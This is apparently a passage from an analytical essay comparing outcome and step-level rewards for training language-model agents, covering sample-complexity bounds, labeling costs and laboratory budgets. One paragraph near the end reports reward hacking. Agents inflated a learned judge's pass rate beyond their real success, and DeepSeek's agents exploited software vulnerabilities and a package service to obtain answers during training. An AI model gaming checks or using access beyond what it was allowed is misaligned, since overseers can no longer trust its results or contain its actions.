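*H* is the number of steps, *N* the number of trajectories, *R* the number of candidate reward functions and δ the accepted chance that the bound fails. *C* measures coverage, meaning how much more often the new policy visits any state and takes a given action there than the policy that produced the data did.

Outcome supervision is therefore harder than step-level supervision by at most a factor that grows as a power of the number of steps, *H*. Under this bound, the number of trajectories needed for a given accuracy grows with the cube of *H*, so going from 12 to 50 steps could require 72 times as many. The actual increase may be much smaller, because the theorem only gives an upper limit.

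Coverage is a bigger problem for language-model agents. If a new policy is 10% more likely to take each action in a 50-step trajectory, it is 117 times as likely to produce that exact trajectory. Jia and colleagues' theorem avoids this multiplication when many trajectories pass through the same states. But a language model usually acts on the whole text so far, and if a state includes all of that text, only one path leads to it. *C* can then be as large as the ratio for whole trajectories, so the theorem gives much weaker support for outcome rewards in long coding tasks.

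The same paper proves that advantages can serve as optimal step-level rewards, whereas using each action's expected value as the reward can lead to a worse policy. This favours methods such as BPO and CRR, which compare an action with its alternatives, over using *Math-Shepherd*'s success rates directly as rewards.

When an agent has to explore for itself, the gap can be much larger. *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Jia and colleagues, 2025) presents an algorithm that learns efficiently from outcomes under certain conditions, but it also describes a two-step task where the number of attempts needed with outcome rewards grows exponentially with the number of dimensions in the reward function. With step-level rewards, it grows roughly with the square of that number. Even a short task can therefore need step-level rewards if its reward is complicated enough.

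*The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) derives how much step labels reduce the number of examples needed to train a verifier, a model that checks a chain of reasoning steps. Compared with labeling only the outcome, labeling each of *n* steps reduces that number by a factor of about *n* / ln *n*, which is 6.7 for 20 steps and 12.8 for 50. The paper recommends step labels only when the chain has no redundant steps, and states that outcome labels are just as efficient otherwise.

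If the 12.8-fold saving applied to agent training, it would set a maximum price for labels. Producing 12.8 reference trajectories costs about $3.83 and producing one costs 30 cents, so the developer could spend up to $3.53 on labels for that one trajectory, or 7 cents per step. Text judges and SeekJudge cost far less, while human labels and eight continuations from every step cost far more. The true maximum is probably lower because real labels contain errors and real attempts contain redundant steps.

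### Environment budgets and compute budgets

In September 2025, The Information reported that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on training environments over the following year. Barber and Denain compare this with OpenAI's projected spending of about $19 billion on computing for research and development in 2026, roughly double the 2025 figure. The comparison is rough because the figures come from different companies and OpenAI's includes much more than reinforcement learning.

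At $1,000 per task, $1 billion buys a million tasks. Training on them would cost $2.4 billion by Mechanize's estimate of $2,400 per task, or $10 million to $1 billion by Redwood's estimate.

The cost of adding step-level rewards to such a purchase could range from almost nothing to more than everything else combined. With 320 attempts per task and 50 steps per attempt, a million tasks produce 16 billion steps. The table applies the earlier per-step prices to that total, though those prices come from much smaller systems.

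| Source of step scores | Cost for 16 billion steps |
|---|---|
| Text judge, one reading per attempt | $5 million |
| SeekJudge's tokens | $6–10 million |
| Four branches per attempt, at CRR's relative cost | $80 million |
| Human labels, low case | $5 billion |
| Eight continuations from every step | $19 billion |

Eight-way branching would use up OpenAI's projected budget. A judge would cost at most 1% of the price of the tasks, so a laboratory that can buy the tasks can afford one.

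Outsiders know little about which rewards closed laboratories use. Barber and Denain describe the market for environments as largely closed to outsiders. Even the sellers may not know whether a customer uses an environment for reinforcement learning or to produce example attempts for the model to imitate. Ord had to estimate the length of training attempts from DeepSeek's figures because the major laboratories don't usually publish theirs. The lack of an announcement from a closed laboratory is therefore only weak evidence that it doesn't use step-level rewards.

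### Reasons other than price

Having people label every step, or branching from every step, is expensive enough to explain why a laboratory wouldn't do it. A laboratory that avoids a cheap judge is more likely to be concerned about errors. SeekJudge misses two-thirds of the wrong steps on CUAStepBench, and a judge that misreads one kind of action can teach the same bad habit across thousands of tasks.

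Any learned score calls for caution because agents can learn to exploit it. CUAJudge's pass rate, for example, rose far more than its agents' real success. Agents can also get around programmatic checks. During training, DeepSeek's agents exploited recently disclosed software vulnerabilities, and some obtained answers through a service that supplies software packages. DeepSeek responded by tightening permissions and network rules. An engineer can often close a loophole like this for all tasks at once, whereas fixing one in a judge may require new labels and retraining.

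Engineering effort may matter as much as accuracy. A laboratory needs a final check anyway to know whether its agent works, but a step-level reward is an extra system that has to suit many kinds of tasks and keep working as the agent improves. In *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash*, DeepSeek judges that improving data and environments currently brings much higher returns than new training algorithms. If that is right, an estimate of the effort behind a step-level reward should count the tasks its engineers could have built instead.

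Step scores can also save money without serving as rewards. Chen and colleagues at SemiAnalysis list early pruning, in which a value model or an intermediate check stops an attempt that is unlikely to be useful, as one way to run a training system. Stopping the reference trajectory halfway saves about 15 cents, while a text judge could read the first half for less than a cent. If the judge wrongly stops an attempt, the system loses one that might have succeeded, but it doesn't directly reward a bad action.
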